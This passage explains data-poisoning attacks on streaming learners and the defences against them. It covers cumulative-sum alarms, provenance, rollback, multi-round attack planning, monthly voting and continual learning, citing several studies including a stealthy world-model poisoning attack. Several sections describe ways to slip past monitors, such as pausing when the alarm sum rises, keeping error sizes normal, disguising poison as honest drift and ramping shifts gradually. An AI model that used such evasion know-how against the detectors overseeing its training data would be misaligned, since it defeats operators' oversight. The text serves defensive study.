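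Nelson did not test an attack made of many individually harmless points, but it is probably the hardest case for this defence. Suppose a sphere detector holds 1,000 honest points. Tested separately, a new point at the edge moves the mean by a thousandth of a radius, whether it is poisoned or honest. But honest points fall on all sides, so their effects mostly cancel. A thousand honest points at the edge, each equally likely to be on the left or the right, would typically move the mean about 0.016 radii, while a thousand poisoned points sent one at a time move it 0.69 radii.

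The quiz makes this worse because it counts whole messages. A point that does not change the classification of any quiz message has a measured effect of zero, however many similar points follow. The operator could test new points in batches, so that their effects add up before he measures them, but rejecting a batch also discards the honest points in it.

### Adding up small shifts over time

The cumulative-sum alarm is designed for changes that are too small to notice in any one round. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial inspection. In round $t$, the operator subtracts a reference value from the mean of the new batch and divides the result by the standard error of that mean, which is its typical random error. The result, $z_t$, averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when nothing has changed. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, he calculates

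$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ drains the sum a little in each round, so that ordinary fluctuations do not pile up.

With the common settings $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, an attack that shifts every batch by one standard error raises the sum by 0.5 per round on average, so the sum reaches the threshold in about ten rounds. If the attack shifts every batch by only 0.4 standard errors, the sum falls by 0.1 per round on average and keeps returning to zero instead of building up.

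Chance fluctuations can still set off the alarm. A standard approximation gives an average wait for an alarm of about 940 rounds when nothing is wrong and about 60 rounds under a shift of 0.4. So the smaller attack can be detected, but the operator may have to wait a long time, and an attacker who can work out the sum can pause whenever it rises. If the operator lowered $k$ to 0.2, he would have to raise $h$ to about 9.8 to keep the same rate of false alarms, and the average wait under a shift of 0.4 would fall only to about 43 rounds.

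### Why the reference must not follow the estimate

The choice of reference matters more than the settings. Suppose an attacker supplies every point and places each batch mean 0.4 standard errors beyond the last. For simplicity, suppose also that the estimate moves to each new batch mean and that there is no random noise. If the operator compares each batch with the current estimate, $z_t$ is 0.4 in every round, the sum never rises above zero, and after 50 rounds the estimate has moved 20 standard errors. If the operator instead compares each batch with a fixed reference, $z_t$ is 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2, and so on. The alarm sounds in the sixth round, when the batch mean has moved 2.4 standard errors.

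The same is true when most of the data are honest. If a sphere detector has a radius of three standard deviations and an attacker supplies 5% of the points, the mean of a new batch is at first 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the estimate. This gap shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches its ceiling of 0.158, so comparing batches with the estimate no longer reveals the attack, even though it continues. The batch means stay about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the original centre throughout the attack.

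A fixed reference has the same drawback as a fixed sphere, because if the honest data changes permanently, the alarm keeps sounding until someone chooses a new reference.

### How many points detection takes

A shift of 0.15 standard deviations is small compared with the scatter of individual points, so the operator has to average many of them to see it. The standard error of the mean of $m$ points is $1/\sqrt m$ standard deviations. For the shift to equal three standard errors,

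$$0.15 = \frac{3}{\sqrt m}, \qquad m = \left(\frac{3}{0.15}\right)^2 = 400$$

With exactly 400 points, random error will put the batch mean below the three-standard-error line about half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the operator needs between 800 and 900 points.

The number of points rises with the inverse square of the attacker's share. The table assumes that the poisoned points always lie three standard deviations out. It converts points into time using the traffic of the Fraunhofer web server, about 14,500 requests a day.

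| Attacker's share | Shift of the batch mean | Points needed | Time on that server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 0.15 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 1% | 0.03 | 10,000 | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 1,000,000 | 69 days |

Attackers who control a smaller share of the data take longer to detect, but they can also do less harm to a mean. Language models lack this protection, because a tiny share of the data can be enough for a backdoor.

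A cumulative-sum alarm needs about as much data as a single large batch. With batches of 44 points, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations equals one standard error of the batch mean, so the alarm sounds after about ten batches, or 450 points. With batches of seven, the same shift is only 0.4 standard errors, so an operator who updates the alarm that often would have to lower $k$.

These figures assume that the operator knows which direction to watch. If the attack direction is unknown in 100 dimensions, they could test the overall length of the shift instead. Random errors in the other 99 dimensions then add noise, so detecting a shift of 0.15 at the same level takes about 1,900 points.

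### Poisoning or natural change

Neither calculation shows why the mean has moved, but the spread of the data can help the operator find out. If honest traffic shifts by 0.15 standard deviations as a whole, its variance stays at 1, whereas if 5% of the points sit three standard deviations out in one direction, the variance in that direction rises to 1.38. With normally distributed data, the operator could detect this rise at three standard errors after about 130 points, sooner than the shift in the mean.

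An attacker can make his attack look like an honest shift, but he has to send three times as many points. If he supplies 15% of the data and places his points one standard deviation out, the mean moves by the same 0.15, but the variance changes by only about 2%, which takes more than 35,000 points to detect.

An operator can also mistake honest drift for an attack. Suppose a website gains a new group of honest users who supply 5% of its requests, and those requests lie three standard deviations from the old mean. The mean and variance then change exactly as they would under the attack, so the operator would need to know something about where the requests came from to tell the two cases apart.

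### An alarm tested on a world model

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (June 2026) shows how an attack can pass even an alarm with a fixed reference. The attack targets world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The attacker alters up to a tenth of the records used to train the model further, changing the recorded response of the environment. He is stronger than the attacker of the sphere detector because he can edit existing data, not just add new data.

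The defender keeps a copy of the model from before the update. For each record, the alarm measures how far this copy's prediction is from the recorded outcome, and it keeps a cumulative sum of these errors. A score of 0.5 means the alarm separates poisoned from clean data no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. On a simulated robot task of pushing an object, the alarm scored 0.86 against a crude version of the attack and 0.51 against a stealthy version. On another task, in which a simulated human figure walks, it scored 0.52 against the stealthy version.

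The stealthy attack worked because it kept the size of the errors normal. World models always make some errors, and the attacker's program penalised any alteration that was larger or smaller than the clean model's error on the same record. In most tasks, the average error on the poisoned dataset stayed close to its normal level, but the altered records together pushed training in a harmful direction. The alarm added up only the sizes of the errors, so it accumulated little excess. An alarm that added up the errors with their directions might detect more, and the study does not rule out that stronger detectors would succeed.

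In the study's main results, which used settings that favoured stealth, the attack lowered the agent's performance by 4% to 25% across twelve tasks. Settings that put less weight on stealth generally did more harm. The alarm may therefore limit how much harm an attacker risks doing, even when it never goes off. Another defence, which left out the 20% of records with the largest errors at each training step, seems to have backfired, as the agent performed even worse. The study's conjecture is that this defence removed honest records and kept poisoned ones.

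The damage was easier to see after training. On the pushing task, the updated model's prediction errors in the real environment were about twice as large as before. An operator who tests each new model on trusted data before using it might notice this and could then go back to the old one.

### Going back, and knowing where data came from

Rollback, which restores a saved estimate, helps only if the estimate was saved before the attack began. The detection times above therefore indicate how long an operator needs to keep copies. Copies from the last few days may be enough against a 1% share, but against 0.1% the operator would need a copy more than two months old, and restoring it would also erase the honest change since then.

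If he has stored the data and knows which points are poisoned, he can remove only those. For a mean $c$ of $N$ points, taking out $m$ of them gives exactly

$$c' = \frac{Nc - \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j}{N - m}$$

This doesn't fully undo an attack on a sphere detector, because the shifted sphere may have rejected honest points that the original would have accepted. To recover them, the operator has to store rejected points too and rerun the whole sequence without the poison. Neural networks have no such formula, so the operator would normally retrain from an earlier copy.

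If the detector discards old data, the defender can also wait, provided that the attack has ended and the sphere still accepts honest points. Under average-out, 5% of the poison's weight remains after three windows of honest arrivals. A detector that keeps all its data recovers much more slowly. If it holds 1,000 honest and 1,000 poisoned points, it needs another 18,000 honest ones before the poisoned share falls to 5%.

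Removing selected points requires provenance, a record of who supplied each point and when. This record also makes detection much faster. If the 5% of points that are poisoned all come from one account, the operator can average that account's points separately. The mean of just four of them is three standard deviations from the centre, or six standard errors, since the standard error is 0.5 standard deviations. If the operator averages all accounts' points together, it takes 400 points for the mean to be three standard errors from the centre.

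The attacker can respond by sending one point from each of many accounts, but a limit on points per account at least makes the attack harder. He needs about 2,600 requests a day to supply the 15.2% of traffic that the most distant exploit required on the Fraunhofer server. If the detector trains on at most ten requests a day from each source, he needs 260 sources. How much this hinders him depends on how easily he can create them, and Steinhardt and colleagues point out that opening a user account may be all it takes to inject data. The limit would also remove some data from the busiest honest users.

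In the world-model study, the attacker might get at the records through a compromised logging system or an insider's access. If the robot digitally signed each record as it was created, the operator could detect later changes, unless the attacker controlled the robot or its key. Signatures wouldn't help against someone who sends his own requests to a web server, because the server's records of those requests are genuine.

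## Planning an attack over many rounds when no formula exists (2018–2026)

An attacker who moves a plain mean doesn't have to plan where to put his points, because the push that gains most now also leaves him best placed later. This isn't true of many other learners, so the attacker has to search for a good sequence by computer. In one simulated attack on a clustering method, looking ahead cut the attacker's total cost by 65%, compared with 7% for a greedy attack.

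### When greed is enough

Suppose the next displacement depends only on the current one, $D$, and on the new point. A greedy attack is then optimal if increasing $D$ never rules out a point or reduces the displacement that point produces. After the first round, the greedy attacker's displacement is at least as large as any rival's. In each later round, the greedy attacker could keep it so by adding the same point as the rival, and the greedy choice does at least as well as that point.

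Average-out meets these conditions on average, even when honest points keep arriving. Each honest point removes only a fraction $1/n$ of the mean's displacement. A mean that has moved further is therefore pulled back more, but never ends up behind one that had moved less.

A greedy attack can fail when poisoned points interfere with each other. Under nearest-out, for example, a careless attacker leaves behind old points that he can no longer replace. Greed also fails when the attacker's objective penalises effort, because a push is penalised once but may benefit him for many rounds. Even with a plain mean, an attacker with a limited budget has to plan how many points to send in each round.

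### The attacker's choice and the learner's fit

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave a general description of an attack on a single training. The attacker turns the original data $D_0$ into $D$, and the learner fits a model $\hat\theta_D$ to the result. (In this formula $D$ is a dataset, not a displacement.) The attacker solves

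$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta_D \in \arg\min_\theta O_L(D,\theta)$$

where $R_A$ measures how far the model is from what he wants, $E_A$ measures his effort, and $O_L$ is the quantity that the learner minimises. The problem has two levels because the attacker can't evaluate a choice of data without working out how the learner will respond to it.

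For a mean, the lower level is easy to solve because the best fit is the average. Most learners have no such formula, and two-level problems are hard to solve in general. Mei and Zhu's method works for learners with a convex objective and data that the attacker can change smoothly. The slope of the learner's objective is zero at the best fit, so they replace the lower level with the equation that sets this slope to zero. The equation also gives how the fit changes when a data point moves slightly, which lets the attacker improve the poisoned data step by step.

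They tested the method on a classifier of 1,600 wines, where the attacker wanted alcohol content to look like the only feature that mattered. The optimised attack took an effort of 370, against 515 for a simple rule that moved each point separately. On a spam filter that the attacker wanted to ignore the word "credit", the optimised attack took an effort of 232, against 390 for the simple rule.

In Mei and Zhu's third example, the best attack depends heavily on how effort is defined. The data are the number of days per year on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000, and a fitted line falls by about 0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to change the counts to hide this warming trend. If effort is the sum of squared changes, their formula spreads the attack over all the years, from five days fewer in 1900 to five days more in 2000. If effort is the sum of absolute changes,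 the best attack alters one year at the end of the series by about 172 days. This total is smaller than the first attack's 255 days, but anyone who looked at the data would notice the altered year.

### Several poisoned points in one regression

Even when a model is trained only once, an attacker who chooses points one at a time can end up with the wrong set. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, prove where the best points lie for one kind of regression. They study learned indexes, which use a fitted line to predict the position of a number, called a key, in a sorted list. The system then searches near that position, so a worse fit makes searches slower. The attacker adds keys to make the fit as bad as possible, but each added key must be an unused whole number between the smallest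 and largest honest keys.

A single poisoned key increases the error most when it is placed next to an honest key. As the poisoned key moves across the gap between two honest neighbours, the error rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so it is always greatest at one end of the gap.

With several poisoned keys, each poisoned key in the best attack must be next to an honest key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other poisoned keys. Otherwise, the attacker could always increase the error by sliding the isolated block one way or the other. With seven honest keys and two poisoned ones, this leaves at most 91 arrangements to check, however large the gaps between honest keys are.

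The theorem does not make greed optimal, because each added key raises the rank of every key above it and so changes the effect of the next one. Sato and colleagues give the honest keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39 as an example. Their error formula gives these values:

| Added keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1281 |
| 12 | 0.2984 |
| 37 | 0.2977 |
| 12, then 10 (greedy) | 0.5600 |
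| 37, then 38 (best pair) | 0.6018 |

The greedy attacker starts with key 12 because it is better than key 37 by 0.0007. With two keys, he ends up 0.0418 below the best pair.

The greedy attack usually does almost as well as the best possible attack. In 3,000 small cases for which Sato and colleagues could compute the optimum, the greedy attack always reached at least 93.3% of it. For larger datasets, they calculated an upper limit for any attack, which was on average 1.03 times the greedy result and at most 1.25 times. For this learner, an operator can therefore estimate the worst case reasonably well with the greedy attack, which takes little compute.

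### The sequence as a control problem

When a learner updates many times, the attacker's problem resembles steering a vehicle. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, set it up in the terms of control theory:

- The state is the learner's current model together with the honest point that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered point that the attacker passes on in its place.
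- The cost in each round is a weighted distance between the model and the attacker's target, plus the size of the alteration.

The attacker wants the smallest total penalty, with later rounds discounted slightly. He knows the learner's update rule and the data so far, but not what will arrive next. Unlike the sphere attacker, he can alter every arriving point, but each alteration adds to the penalty.

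A two-round example shows why the attacker should look ahead. Suppose the estimate is 10 units from the target and stays where it is unless he moves it. In each round he moves it $u$ units toward the target, and his loss is $u^2$ for the effort plus the square of the remaining distance.

A greedy attacker minimises $u^2 + (10-u)^2$ in the first round, so he moves 5 units and incurs a loss of 50. In the second round he moves 2.5 units and incurs a loss of 12.5, for a total of 62.5.

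The planner works backwards. From a distance of $d$, the last round costs at least $d^2/2$. In the first round he therefore minimises

$$u^2 + (10-u)^2 + \frac{(10-u)^2}{2}$$

and moves 6 units. He pays 52, more than the greedy attacker, but starts the second round only 4 units away and pays 8. His total is 60.

Planning reduces the total loss by only 4% here, but it can reduce it far more in a long attack when effort is heavily penalised. If the effort penalty is $100u^2$ and the attack goes on indefinitely, the greedy attacker closes 1% of the remaining distance per round, for a total loss of about 5,025. The best plan closes 9.5% per round, for a total loss of 951. Over just two rounds with the same penalty, the total would be 196 for the greedy attacker and 195 for the best plan.

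### How much the planners gained

Zhang and colleagues attacked soft k-means, a clustering method that keeps several centres and moves each a little towards every new point. The honest data came from two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1. The learner's centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to move them out to −3 and 3 while the honest data drew them inwards.

One planner used the data seen so far to generate plausible future data, computed the best alterations for the next 100 rounds, applied only the first and planned again. The other used reinforcement learning before the attack to learn a rule for choosing alterations, and never changed that rule. The table gives the total costs over 500 rounds.

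| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planner that recomputes every round | 1,265 |
| Planner with a rule learned in advance | 1,267 |
| Attacker who knows all future data | 1,256 |

Knowing the future improved the attacker's result by less than 1%. The learner moved a centre by at most 1% of its distance from a new point, so each alteration had only a tiny immediate effect. The greedy attacker did badly because he considered only that immediate effect, although it lasts for dozens of rounds. With the costs used here, and ignoring the second centre, he would move a centre by about 0.1% of its distance to the target in each round, while honest points pull it by 1% of its distance to their own mean.

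The pattern was similar on ten real datasets, five with soft k-means and five with logistic regression, a standard classifier. On all ten, the greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack. The recomputing planner matched the attacker with perfect foresight on the seven datasets where it could look 80 rounds ahead. On the other three, Zhang and colleagues limited it to 20 rounds to save computing time, and the learned rule did better. Planning an attack of 300 rounds took up to 24 hours on a 12-core machine.

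They also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by estimating the honest distribution from data. With their discount rate and honest data drawn from 1,000 distinct points, the limit is uninformative until the attacker has seen more than 13 million samples, but their planners had only 1,000 in advance. The evidence that planning works comes from the experiments, in which the honest distribution never changed. Planning might be harder against traffic that drifts.

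### Which points in a stream to alter

An attacker who can alter only a few points must also choose when to alter them. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a classifier that takes one small training step for each of 400 arriving points. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may change up to $K$ points. The goal is to damage the final model in one version of the problem, and all the models along the way in the other.

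They compared three ways of choosing positions. The first repeatedly adjusts the point with the greatest effect on the attacker's goal, wherever it is in the stream. This search chooses points greedily but accounts for later training steps. The second finds the best unbroken run of points. The third, called Teach-and-Reinforce, alters a group of points at the start and spreads the remaining changes evenly over the stream.

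The first two were generally the most effective against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce was generally the most effective against all the models. Attacks designed for a fixed dataset and simply reversing labels both did worse than the best of the three. The best positions depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Learning rate | Where to attack the final model | Where to attack all the models |
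|---|---|---|
| Constant, or falling slowly | Near the end | Near the start, or spread out |
| Falling quickly | Near the start | Near the start |

A simple calculation explains the column for the final model. Suppose the learner's error has curvature $\mu$, as in the parabola used earlier, and the learning rate at step $t$ is $c/t$. The influence of point $t$ on the final model is then proportional to

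$$t^{\,\mu c - 1}$$

The earliest points matter most if $\mu c$ is below 1, and the latest matter most if it is above 1. A mean that keeps every point has $\mu c = 1$, so all its points count equally. With a constant learning rate, each step slightly reduces the influence of earlier points, which favours late attacks.

The attacks worked best when the learning rate fell quickly, probably because the model then depends on a few early points. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the models from the second half of training so that no small group of points dominates, but they did not test this defence.

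### Limiting an attack by its dates

An operator often can't limit how many points an attacker sends, but the data are usually dated. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure an attack by its earliness, the time from the first poisoned point to the end of data collection, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned point to the last. In their model, the attacker can send any number of points but can't backdate them. If collection ends in December and the attacker is active from July to September, the earliness is six months and the duration is three, counting both end months.

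The defence trains a separate classifier on each month's data and lets the latest 24 vote. An attack that began eight months ago can affect at most eight votes. If all 24 classifiers agree, no attack that began within the last 11 months can change the result. If the vote is 20 to 4, an attack lasting seven months still can't reverse it, even if the attacker picks the seven most favourable months. Training each classifier on several months of data weakens the protection, because one poisoned month then affects several votes. If every classifier used a year of data, a single month could affect 12 of the 24.

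Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which the classifiers sorted into 41 categories. The vote was provably safe for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Without voting, the best classifier was right only 54% of the time, so many headlines had no correct prediction to protect.

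The guarantee fails if the attacker can keep up the attack for more than half of the voting period, which a patient attacker may be able to do. An operator could protect a mean similarly by taking the median of 24 monthly means, as long as no moving sphere screens the data.

### A theory of poisoned tasks

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* studies when the damage from poisoning disappears if training goes on long enough. A model learns $T$ tasks in turn, with a penalty for moving far from its previous state. The attacker poisons $K$ of the tasks, and in each one the average squared size of the changes may not exceed a budget $M$.

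The simplest case in the theory is a running average. If $y_t$ is the honest value from task $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the attacker's change, the estimate becomes

$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(y_t + \eta_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the weight that the defender gives to the past. A constant $c_t$ of $1-1/n$ gives average-out, and $c_t = (t-1)/t$ gives a mean that keeps everything.

If the attacker adds the same shift $\sqrt M$ to every task, the estimate ends up wrong by $\sqrt M$ whatever weights the defender chooses, unless the defender stops learning from new tasks. If he instead uses the same budget to add random noise with an average of zero to every task, much of it cancels. Over 100 tasks with a budget of $M=4$, the shift causes a squared error of 4, while the noise adds only 0.04 to the squared error of a mean that weights all tasks equally. Average-out cancels less of the noise, and its squared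 error levels off at $M/(2n-1)$ as tasks accumulate.

The general results follow the same pattern:

| Poisoned tasks | Attacker's change | Budget per task | Does the error vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of all tasks | Shift | Even if bounded | No guarantee |
| A fixed fraction of all tasks | Zero-mean noise | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Either | Unlimited | Yes, with a check between tasks |
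| A fixed fraction of all tasks | Zero-mean noise | Bounded | Yes, roughly as $M/T$ |

In the first row, the attacker can move the estimate only by a limited amount. If he adds a fixed shift to 5% of the tasks and all tasks count equally, the average error is 5% of that shift. This error never goes away, much like the error at the ceiling for a sphere detector.

### The check between tasks

The check compares two consecutive updates in a way that removes the influence of all earlier tasks. For the running average, the score is the difference between the values from the two latest tasks. If the score is too high, the system discards both tasks, because the score doesn't identify which one the attacker poisoned.

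The proven threshold is very loose unless the defender knows something about the honest noise. For 100 tasks and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the running average needs a threshold of 63 standard deviations of that noise. If the noise is normal, about 5 is enough. With the threshold at 63, ten separate attacks just below it could move an equally weighted mean of 100 tasks by 6.3 standard deviations. With 10,000 tasks, the threshold is ten times higher but each task has a hundredth of the weight, so ten attacks just below the threshold could move the mean by 0.63 standard deviations.

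In general, the theorem gives a squared error of order $K^2/T$. This does not depend on the budget $M$, because the check rejects any change that is too large. If the noise can have any shape, the error vanishes only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The tighter threshold for well-behaved noise allows $K$ to grow faster than $\sqrt T$, though still more slowly than $T$.

Poisoning several tasks in a row may be more effective than the $K^2$ rate suggests. Because the score for the running average depends only on the change from one task to the next, the attacker could raise the shift gradually, as in the boiling-frog attack on network monitors. Over ten consecutive tasks, shifts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 thresholds would total 30 thresholds, compared with 10 for ten separate attacks of one threshold each.

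In the experiments, the attacks hit ten randomly chosen tasks out of 100. The check used a practical rule that flagged scores well above their recent average and caught every attack on two image datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack.

Discarding suspicious tasks does not help if the attacker adds noise to nearly all of them. The second defence relies more heavily on what was learned earlier in the directions where noise would do the most damage. Without this defence, the attacker can concentrate noise where the data contain the least information. The defence has been proven to speed up recovery only in a special case of linear regression, but it also helped on CIFAR-100.

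A method that stores clean examples from earlier tasks and retrains on them held up better than an ordinary penalty when the attacker shifted ten tasks, but did much worse when the attacker added carefully chosen noise throughout.
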